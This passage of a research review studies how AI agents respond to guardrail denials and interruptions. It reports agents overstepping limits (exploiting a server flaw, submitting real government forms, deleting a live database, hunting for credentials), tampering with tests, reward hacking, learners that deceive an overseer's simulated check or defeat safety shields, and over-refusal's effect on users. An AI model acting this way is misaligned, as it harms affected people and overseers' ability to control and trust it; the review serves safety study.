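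The advice after a block accounts for only part of the improvement, because MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished duties after permitted calls and stops it from declaring the task finished too early. MENTOR depends on an AI model's translation of the written procedures. If that translation is wrong, MENTOR will direct the agent to the wrong step just as firmly.

These results support explaining denials to agents that are trying to follow the rules, but explanations can also help someone probing a guardrail for weaknesses.

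### Agents that keep trying

Many denials come with no explanation because they come from ordinary computer security that predates the agents. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks. They compared an open environment with a locked-down one, where the agents could reach only approved internet addresses, could write to only a few folders and could not gain administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary errors.

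In the locked-down environment, agents were blocked at least once in 675 of 2,051 trials with complete records, about a third. Agents that were denied access to an internet address received an average of 10.5 such denials per trial, while those denied administrator rights received an average of 1.4. Agents evidently repeat some kinds of denied action much more than others.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions. The other 82 ended as follows:

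| Result | Open environment | Locked-down environment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up in response to the restrictions. They worked longer, and more of them ran out of time or delivered something wrong.

Some of that extra work was useful. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times in each environment on each of two tasks, with the operating system enforcing the limits throughout. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built replacements for things it could not reach, such as by compiling its own tools. Its success rate held at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The paper calls this "workaround construction", but building a tool from permitted parts is a compliant route as this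 report uses the term.

Persistence could not have completed the seven impossible tasks. An agent that recognised this should have stopped and asked for help, but the agents in this study had nobody to ask.

### Giving the agent a way to ask for help

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested what happens when agents can ask. They took 102 solvable programming repairs and broke the environment in 12 ways, for example by making the source code read-only. Eight models attempted the tasks, with up to 80 steps per attempt. For every run with a lasting fault, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong.

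In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash had evidence by step five that only someone with higher privileges could make the code writable again. The agent kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights, disabled the test its repair was supposed to pass, and stopped when it ran out of steps.

Each model tried each task with and without an extra tool that ends the run and files a request for human help. The comparison below covers 4,271 pairs of runs in which the task needed outside help and the agent had collected enough evidence in both runs.

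| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with at least one unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The number of runs with unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords, reading protected credentials or tampering with tests, fell from about 166 to 29, a factor of 5.7. Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to do something unsafe, but that probably explains only part of the fall, because the number of further calls dropped by a factor of only 2.2.

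Even before they had the tool, the agents could stop by ending the run and marking their work as unverified. The tool and its instructions apparently made it more acceptable to leave a task unfinished. Adding them took little work and did not require retraining any model.

The effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of its runs without the tool and accounted for 24 of the 29 cases that remained. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models asked for help in only 19.7% of runs. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave that model automatic reminders of the evidence it had already seen, and its requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Whenever it asked, the test software removed the obstacle and let it continue, and its rate of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

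Agents can also ask for help too early. Some of the faults were temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls. In ten runs with the tool, the agent handed over such a task without having repaired anything, and all ten runs failed.

An AI judge rated 74.1% of the requests as containing enough information for the recipient to act. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done, which matters when a task is half-finished. In the pharmacy example, a pharmacist might learn that a guardrail had denied the new order, but not that the agent had already cancelled the old one.

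Chen and colleagues studied faults in the environment, not guardrail decisions, and an agent may behave differently when a message explicitly forbids an action. The experiment also involved no real people, who may be busy or careless. Anthropic's paid testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Escalation therefore works best when it is rare, and auto mode's limits on denials help keep it rare.

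### Workarounds on real websites

Some agents have continued past obstacles on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

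In one test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model then went to the real website and submitted the form there.

The safeguard in this case was the practice copy of the form, which kept the model's work away from a real office. No guardrail had denied an action. The copy behaved like a fail-open control, because the model could still reach the real form when the copy disappeared. Without internet access, the same fault would have left the model with nothing to submit.

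According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and nobody processed them.

In another test, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and the model exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete its calculation. This fits the pattern of agents working around an obstacle instead of reporting it. The best-known case in the report doesn't fit that pattern, because nothing had blocked the model beforehand. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms.

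Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence and treats training as part of the cause. Search Engine Journal reports that the company is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, compares the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal test for success but defeats the test's purpose. If a training exercise rewards only the finished result, a model that evades a restriction scores better than one that stops and reports the restriction.

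Chen and colleagues also attribute persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without such rewards. The tasks contributed too, since many of Anthropic's cases began with unclear or impossible instructions. Anthropic warns that a model's own account of its actions is not a reliable guide to its motives.

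Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring work. When the company tested its new safeguards, they blocked all the reported cases, which is a minimum requirement because the company already knew those cases. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents.

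A credential problem can lead to greater damage when a more powerful credential is within reach. In April 2026 a coding agent working for the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem, used a different credential it had found, and deleted the company's live database. The hosting company later recovered the data. An incident in Anthropic's internal log began similarly, when an agent met a login error partway through a task and started searching settings files for other credentials. Auto mode blocks such searches because the credentials may belong to a different task. A company can also keep powerful credentials out of the agent's reach, a protection that does not depend on a classifier's judgement.

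### How often agents work around a block

The available rates differ widely because they count different things. At the low end, Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the company's safety documentation. Most of all the outputs monitored presumably came from tasks where nothing was blocked, and a single task can contain hundreds of outputs.

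Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an even larger search, of about 481 million transcripts. The search found no cases as severe as four known incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This is good evidence that such severe cases are very rare, but little evidence about milder workarounds, which the search did not set out to count.

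Rates are higher in tests that place an obstacle or a temptation in the agent's way. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) built small programming projects with forbidden routes and switched off the agents' usual permission requests. With a guardrail, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps. One of the three agents made all five attempts, and the guardrail stopped them all. Without a guardrail, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The samples are small, but the results are of the same order of magnitude as the 3.89% that Chen and colleagues found.

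Two of these studies can be combined to estimate roughly how often agents make unsafe requests. If a third of runs meet a block, as in the locked-down environment, and 3.89% of those lead to an unsafe request, then about 1.3% of all runs contain one. A company with 10,000 runs a day would see about 130 such runs. If its agents had a way to ask for help, the rate after a block would be 0.68% and the company would see about 22. The real numbers are probably lower, because agents can get past many blocks by permitted means, while the obstacles in Chen and colleagues' experiment required outside help. Many unsafe requests also fail, and both experiments counted attempts that another control had stopped.

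Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting live data, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what. Still, the figures cover harm from the whole session, including any the agent caused after a denial, which a count of blocked actions would miss.

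## How blocks shape later behaviour through context, memory and training

A block can also change what an AI system does later. The refused request stays in the model's context. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that their software searches in later sessions, and a permission can remain there after someone has withdrawn it. If a developer trains a model on tasks in which an overseer stepped in, the interventions can change the model itself.

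### A refused turn in the conversation

Safety classifiers read the earlier conversation again along with the model, so a request that triggered one denial can trigger more.

Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* covers denials by these classifiers, which the company calls refusals. After a denial, the developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the denials will continue. Clearing the conversation in the middle of a task is risky because it also removes the agent's record of what it has done, such as cancelling the Tuesday flight in the travel example.

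Text that doesn't come from the user can also trigger a denial. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check memory, files and search results. When they flag certain kinds of request, the app reruns the request on a less capable model and keeps the conversation there. The user can switch back, but the app may change models again while the flagged request is still in the conversation.

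Developers can set up a similar fallback in their own products. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, after a classifier denies a request, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail. These later replies aren't marked as denials because no classifier denied them, so a developer who counts denials would see only one, even if the user received weaker answers for an hour. The original denial may also have been a mistake, since Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security and biology work can trigger the classifiers.

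A model's own refusals can also affect its later behaviour. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models in August 2026. The study was mainly about a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less, but one of its control conditions is relevant here.

Jordan had AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, write 60 questions that each ask for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Each of the nine models received the questions both at the start of a conversation and after a much larger request on an unrelated topic. The larger request was to rank every institution of some other type, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The models usually declined at least part of that request.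 Jordan ran each question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Answered at the start | Answered after an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% |
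| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% |

After the refusal, five models were less willing to answer and two were more willing. The differences for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 could be due to chance.

The refusal may not have caused the drops. In another condition, the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, and the answer rate still fell for all nine models, by 4 to 35 percentage points. Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 0.3% in both conditions.

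Jordan found clearer evidence in a second set of requests, drawn from public tests and including both harmless and controversial ones. For each model, Jordan kept the requests it sometimes answered and sometimes refused, and five models had at least 30 each. Answering a harmless question first changed a model's answer rate by between −3 and +5 points, while refusing an unrelated request first lowered it by about 6 to 28 points. Opus 5 answered less often after a refusal in this set, although it had answered more often after one in the first set. Each request ran only once per condition, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the answer rate fell after a refusal in all five models.

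One refusal therefore probably makes most models more cautious about borderline requests. All the requests were borderline, so the results don't show that a model will refuse a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, after refusing something else.

The extra caution can also be useful. Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues on test attacks that try to extract harmful answers over several turns. The attacks' success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that difference may arise because the model is more likely to refuse cruder attacks at the start.

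Old instructions can also persist in the context. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models, with users adding to, revising or withdrawing their requests while the agents were working on them. The agents often carried on with outdated assumptions.

### Permissions that survive in memory

When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems keep the old one and mark it as no longer valid, so that people can later see what the agent knew at the time. But if the old fact was a permission, the mark doesn't stop the agent from using it unless software checks the mark each time the agent searches its memory.

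Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems. The basic experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers stored a revoked permission and the rule that had replaced it. For example, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one did not.
2. A user asked an ordinary question, and the memory system returned the records that matched it best.
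3. The agent read the text of those records, without any sign of which one was still valid, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination. None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Two set-ups, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off, returned records correctly marked as revoked. In both, the revoked permission ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials.

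Agents took the action in 81.0% of trials (583 of 720) across the four scenarios where nothing in their standing instructions opposed it, and in 12.9% (116 of 900) across the other five, where the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

One scenario accounts for 83 of those 116 cases, and without it the rate is 4.6%. In that scenario, the revoked policy told the agent to delete all backups after a suspected security breach. It was the only scenario whose prohibition had an exception, for written approval from the head of security, and the only one whose revoked policy claimed priority over other rules. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

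Shen and colleagues also warn against concluding that a prohibition cuts the rate from 81% to 13%. The two groups of scenarios involved different actions and different amounts of other information, and the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition. In some cases, such as deleting audit logs, the models would probably have declined even without a prohibition.

Removing revoked records before the agent could read them reduced the rate to zero across all 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because the agent could not tell which facts were outdated.

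A filter can also remove the wrong record. An early version of the researchers' filter used the order of the search results to guess which of two conflicting rules was older. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

A filter that works correctly can still miss decisions an agent made using the old permission. When the researchers saved an unsafe decision directly as a new record, the filter did not remove it because nobody had revoked that record. The next agent then took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. When the decision instead went through Graphiti's usual process for storing notes, which discarded most of them, the next agent took the unsafe action in 7.5% of runs.

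Review by a second agent helped little when both agents searched the same unfiltered memory. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs. An organisation that withdraws a permission may therefore also have to find the decisions that relied on it, or enforce the current rule with a guardrail that does not depend on the agent's memory.

The researchers tested only outdated permissions. An outdated prohibition could presumably persist in the same way and cause false blocks.

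### How an interruption can bias learning

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. If an overseer keeps interrupting it, the program may learn from the interruptions as well as from the task.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot learns to stay in, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

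An invented example with the same structure shows the arithmetic. A corridor leads to a reward of 10, but half the time an overseer turns the agent back for a reward of 0. Another route always pays 6. The agent keeps a value for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that will follow, and updates it after each step:

New value = old value + α × (target − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Two standard algorithms use different targets for the action of entering the corridor:

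- **Sarsa** uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Half the time this is walking on, worth 10, and half the time it is turning back, worth 0. The average is 5, so the agent learns to take the other route.
- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best next action available. This is always walking on, so the agent values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it.

If both values stand at 5 and α is 0.1, an interrupted trip lowers Sarsa's value to 4.5 and raises Q-learning's to 5.5.

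The Q-learning agent does not learn to avoid interruption, but it earns an average of only 5 per trip, and the overseer has to keep turning it back. The Sarsa agent earns 6 and needs less supervision. However, the same kind of learning could lead it to disable an off switch if it had access to one.

Learning to avoid interruptions can be useful. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward correctly describes the task and that interruptions are unrelated to the task. But if an overseer turns an agent back because a corridor is dangerous, and the reward omits this danger, an agent that learns to avoid the corridor has learned something useful.

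*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change to its value update, which then uses an action chosen by the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer imposed. The paper also proves a weaker version for an idealised agent that no computer could run. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

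The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. An overseer who always turned the agent back at the same place would prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail. The probability that an interruption succeeds, θ, rises towards 1 during training. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of stop button presses would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the failures but also gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Such failures may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for the emergency button on a real machine.

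The result also depends on how the software records an interruption. If it records that the agent turned back and received 0, Q-learning still values walking on at 10. But if it records that the agent walked on and received 0, the value of walking on averages 5, and Q-learning avoids the corridor too. Orseau and Armstrong use the first kind of record. An AI agent's context usually resembles the second, because it shows the proposed tool call followed by the denial.

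"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions to future work. An agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should accept this and also prepare its tasks so that the stop does little harm. According to the paper, this may need a completely different solution.

An agent could be safely interruptible in the 2016 sense and still leave a traveller without a flight. More recent definitions of interruptibility include some of the practical work of handling an interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with these controls. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also requires procedures for resuming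 work safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

### Learners that ignore, anticipate or evade interventions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers many ways an agent's actions can be changed besides stopping it, including safety filters, human overrides and damaged motors.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the rewards. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

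Their version, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without interventions, this equals the probability that the agent chooses a, but interventions can make the two differ. The function depends on the agent's whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who first tests the agent in a simulation.

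In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, an overseer checked what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would cheat there, the overseer aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

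| Algorithm | What the agent learns to do | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa updated with the agent's own choices | Chooses reality and would cheat in both places, so the overseer aborts the task | −3 |
| Sarsa updated with the actions carried out | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Would behave honestly in the simulation, so it passes the check and cheats in reality | 3 |

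All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result.

Q-learning ignores the overseer's interventions. The usual form of Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for how the overseer might change the current action. Evolution strategies, which try variants of a policy and favour those that get the most reward, fully account for the overseer and learn to deceive it.

The agent trained with evolution strategies has the highest reward and no aborted tasks, so an overseer who only counted blocks would consider it safest. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable because its constant attempts to cheat make the flaw in the reward obvious.

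Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because an agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. In one of two other small simulated worlds, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Designers can sometimes avoid both failures by recording the overseer's changes as changes to the action and the whisky's effects as part of the world.

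### Training behind a shield

A shield is a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions while an agent is learning. Developers have used such limits to keep robots from damaging themselves during training. The simplest kind that Langlois and Everitt describe sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. If an agent would choose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids the first, the other two happen with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

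A perfect shield prevents accidents during training, but it also prevents the agent from learning what the forbidden action does. The convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply, because the agent never carries out that action. The agent's estimate of the action's value stays at the designer's initial setting. If that estimate is high, the agent will keep proposing the action and take it as soon as someone removes the shield.

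A designer could keep the shield in place permanently, or subtract some reward each time the agent proposes a forbidden action. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid the action even without the shield. But it also rewards the agent for getting a forbidden action past the shield unnoticed, which can happen when the shield is a trained model. As Langlois and Everitt recount, Saunders and colleagues found that an agent had learned to defeat such a shield with misleading inputs.

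### From simple learners to large models

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa cover learners that keep a table with one value for each action in each state. The experiments with off switches and whisky used small simulated worlds. Large language models have no such table, and developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

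Langlois and Everitt prove that a method which fully maximises reward will take interventions into account, so it may evade them where evasion increases reward. This gives some reason for concern, although in practice training stops well short of fully maximising reward, and developers can penalise evasion. Anthropic's view that training contributed to its models' persistence is consistent with the theory but is not a test of it.

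Jordan and Shen and colleagues tested large models, but they changed only what the models read, without training them. Their results are evidence about context and memory, and don't show whether denials during training make a model more cautious or more evasive.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving every blocked run out of the training data to avoid this problem is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose the corridor is wet half the time, the agent cannot see the water, and the overseer turns the agent back only when the corridor is wet. A dry trip gives a reward of 10, and a wet one would give −20 because the agent would fall. If the developer deletes the interrupted trips, every remaining trip has a reward of 10, so the agent prefers the corridor to the route that gives 6. Without the overseer, the corridor's average reward would be −5. For language models, deleting every run with a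 denial would also remove the examples in which an agent accepted the denial and asked for help.

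## What happens to people who are refused or banned

When a model refuses a request, the person decides what to do next, and the company that runs the model often can't see what they do. Suppose the patient from the pharmacy example has three tablets left on a Friday evening and asks a chatbot how to make them last until Monday. The model refuses because people misuse the drug.

### What a provider can see after a refusal

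The patient has at least five possible next steps:

| Next step | In this example | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Asks again and explains that the prescription is stuck | The new request, if it comes from the same account |
| Give up | Takes the tablets as usual and then has none | Silence |
| Turn to another source | Asks another company's chatbot or an internet forum | Silence |
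| Seek human help | Phones an on-call pharmacist | Silence, unless the patient mentions it later |
| Hide the purpose | Claims to be a student with a textbook question | A request that looks harmless |

If 700 out of 1,000 people send nothing more after a refusal, the provider can't tell whether they phoned a pharmacist, found worse advice elsewhere or stopped their medicine abruptly. The people who write again are also hard to judge, because a patient explaining a real situation and a dealer inventing one could send the same words.

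A ban leaves even less to observe than a refusal does. A new account starts without the history that led to the ban, unless the provider links it to the old one. To learn what people do next, researchers have to ask them or follow them over time.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Much of the research concerns people who use chatbots for emotional support. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal plans or intent. Among 700 million users, that would be about a million people a week.

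In a conceptual paper, Ni and Yang introduced the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that can follow when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They illustrate it with one anonymised social media post and argue by analogy with psychotherapy, where a therapist who ends treatment without a transition is considered to have abandoned the client. They acknowledge that a chatbot conversation lacks the shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability of therapy. The paper makes the harm plausible, but it contains no new data and can't show how often the harm occurs.

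In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 worked in mental health. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the survey, participants rated the effect of refusals in example conversations from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to neutral. Both groups rated the long-term effects (4.1) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.5). Tang and colleagues calculated only descriptive statistics, so these differences could be due to chance.

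Interviewed users described several of the next steps in the table. One turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another was angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend professional help. He said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A third understood that the response was meant to be safe but still felt that nobody could help.

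Some refusals were based on a misunderstanding. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder who might use what he had written. A woman with a disability said she avoided the crisis line chatbots often recommend, because she feared for her privacy and knew a call could bring police to her door.

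The professionals knew that a referral could hurt. One said that just giving a person a crisis number could make it seem that "the AI is hanging up on them". The group still generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's words. One said that clients become angry when a therapist has to report a suicide risk, and that the two can later repair the relationship, which she doubted a chatbot could do.

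Only 13 of the 32 users in the survey had experienced a refusal. The researchers took most of their example conversations from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. The study therefore shows how a refusal can affect someone, but not how many people are affected that way.

### Blame, apology and referral

The wording of a refusal may change what the person does next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used an AI judge to classify the 3,200 responses. 70% of the refusals included an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal. Only 6% referred to the model's own rules, and 23% included no reason.

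Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 apologised in only 0 to 4%. An apology places some of the responsibility for the refusal on the model, whereas giving an ethical reason for refusing places it on the person who asked.

This matters most for requests about suicide and self-harm. Models expressed more empathy in these refusals than in any other category, but in about 40% of them they still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance that staff should be non-judgemental, and with research showing that people who think about self-harm often already feel shame. They did not test how people reacted to the wording, but they cite earlier user studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones.

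In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to write better refusals using methods from crisis counselling. Their template consists of a supportive refusal, a short calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help and a hopeful closing. They compiled 8,019 pairs of requests and responses on self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They then tested two ways of teaching the style to Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model.

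Detailed written instructions raised the average quality score on 500 test requests from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. The share of responses with a referral rose from 65% to 95%. An AI judge gave the scores and looked for several elements that the instructions had told the model to include, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The judge counted whether a referral was present, but Tang's participants complained about referrals they couldn't use.

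The instructions also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. On a separate test, these refusals rose from 13% to 24%. Training the model on the examples made it apply the crisis template too widely, and it sometimes treated a victim or witness of violence as someone planning violence. Barmina and colleagues state that their scores are not direct evidence of users' safety, which would require a separate study with people.

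### Why refusing may still be the better choice

A refusal that upsets someone can still be right. Suicidal crises often pass, and making dangerous means harder to reach is one of the better-supported ways to prevent suicide, so withholding a method may save a life even if the person feels rejected. Continuing the conversation can also do harm. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) mentions two other lawsuits against the company, both over conversations that ChatGPT continued. One comes from the family of a teenager who killed himself after talking with the chatbot, and the other alleges that it amplified the delusions of a man who killed his mother.

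Whether refusals prevent more severe harm than they cause depends on three quantities:

Severe harms prevented = N × p × (1 − k)

Severe harms caused = N × q

N is the number of refusals, and p is the share of refused people who would have caused severe harm, to themselves or others, if they had received the answer and nothing else. k is the share of that group who cause the harm anyway, for example because they find the answer elsewhere. q is the share of all refused people who come to severe harm because of the refusal.

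In an invented example, a model refuses 100,000 requests, p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 50,000. The refusals cause two severe harms. They prevent four if k is 60%, but only one if k is 90%. None of the studies above measured p, k or q. The ratings and interviews cover feelings and remembered reactions, and the tests of wording involved no users. Measuring k would mean following people after a refusal, including to other companies' products. Giving half of them dangerous information for comparison would be unethical.

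The values must also differ greatly by topic. Preventing a single harm from instructions to make a biological weapon could outweigh frustrating a very large number of students. Accurately answering the patient's question about three tablets would probably be safer than any refusal.

### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between a full answer and a refusal. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. A model trained to judge the request has to guess which, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a full answer.

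Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the new training method, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It judges the response instead of the request. One grading model scores how safe the response is, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it clearly explains a refusal and offers safe alternatives that serve the user's underlying goals. To use invented scores, a bare refusal might have a safety score (s) of 1 and a helpfulness score (h) of 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A detailed answer that enables serious harm has an s of 0 and gets a reward of 0. General safety information with a suggestion of whom to ask might have an s of 1 and an h of 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to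 prefer it.

The product of h and s does not make safety an absolute limit. A full answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) would score 0.7, higher than the safe alternative. That may be why an experimental model trained this way did slightly worse than its counterpart on clearly malicious requests for illegal activities. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were mostly minor.

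One study compared safe completions with refusal training in two pairs of models. The experimental pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. In one test, outside reviewers who didn't know which model was which compared responses to 2,000 ChatGPT requests related to illegal activities.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated the more helpful of the pair |
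|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The failures also became less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is good evidence that the method produces safer and more useful text, but weak evidence about what users did next, because the reviewers hadn't sent the requests themselves. When an AI model graded helpfulness instead, the scale defined hard refusals as deserving the lowest mark, so some of the improvement came from the scale itself.

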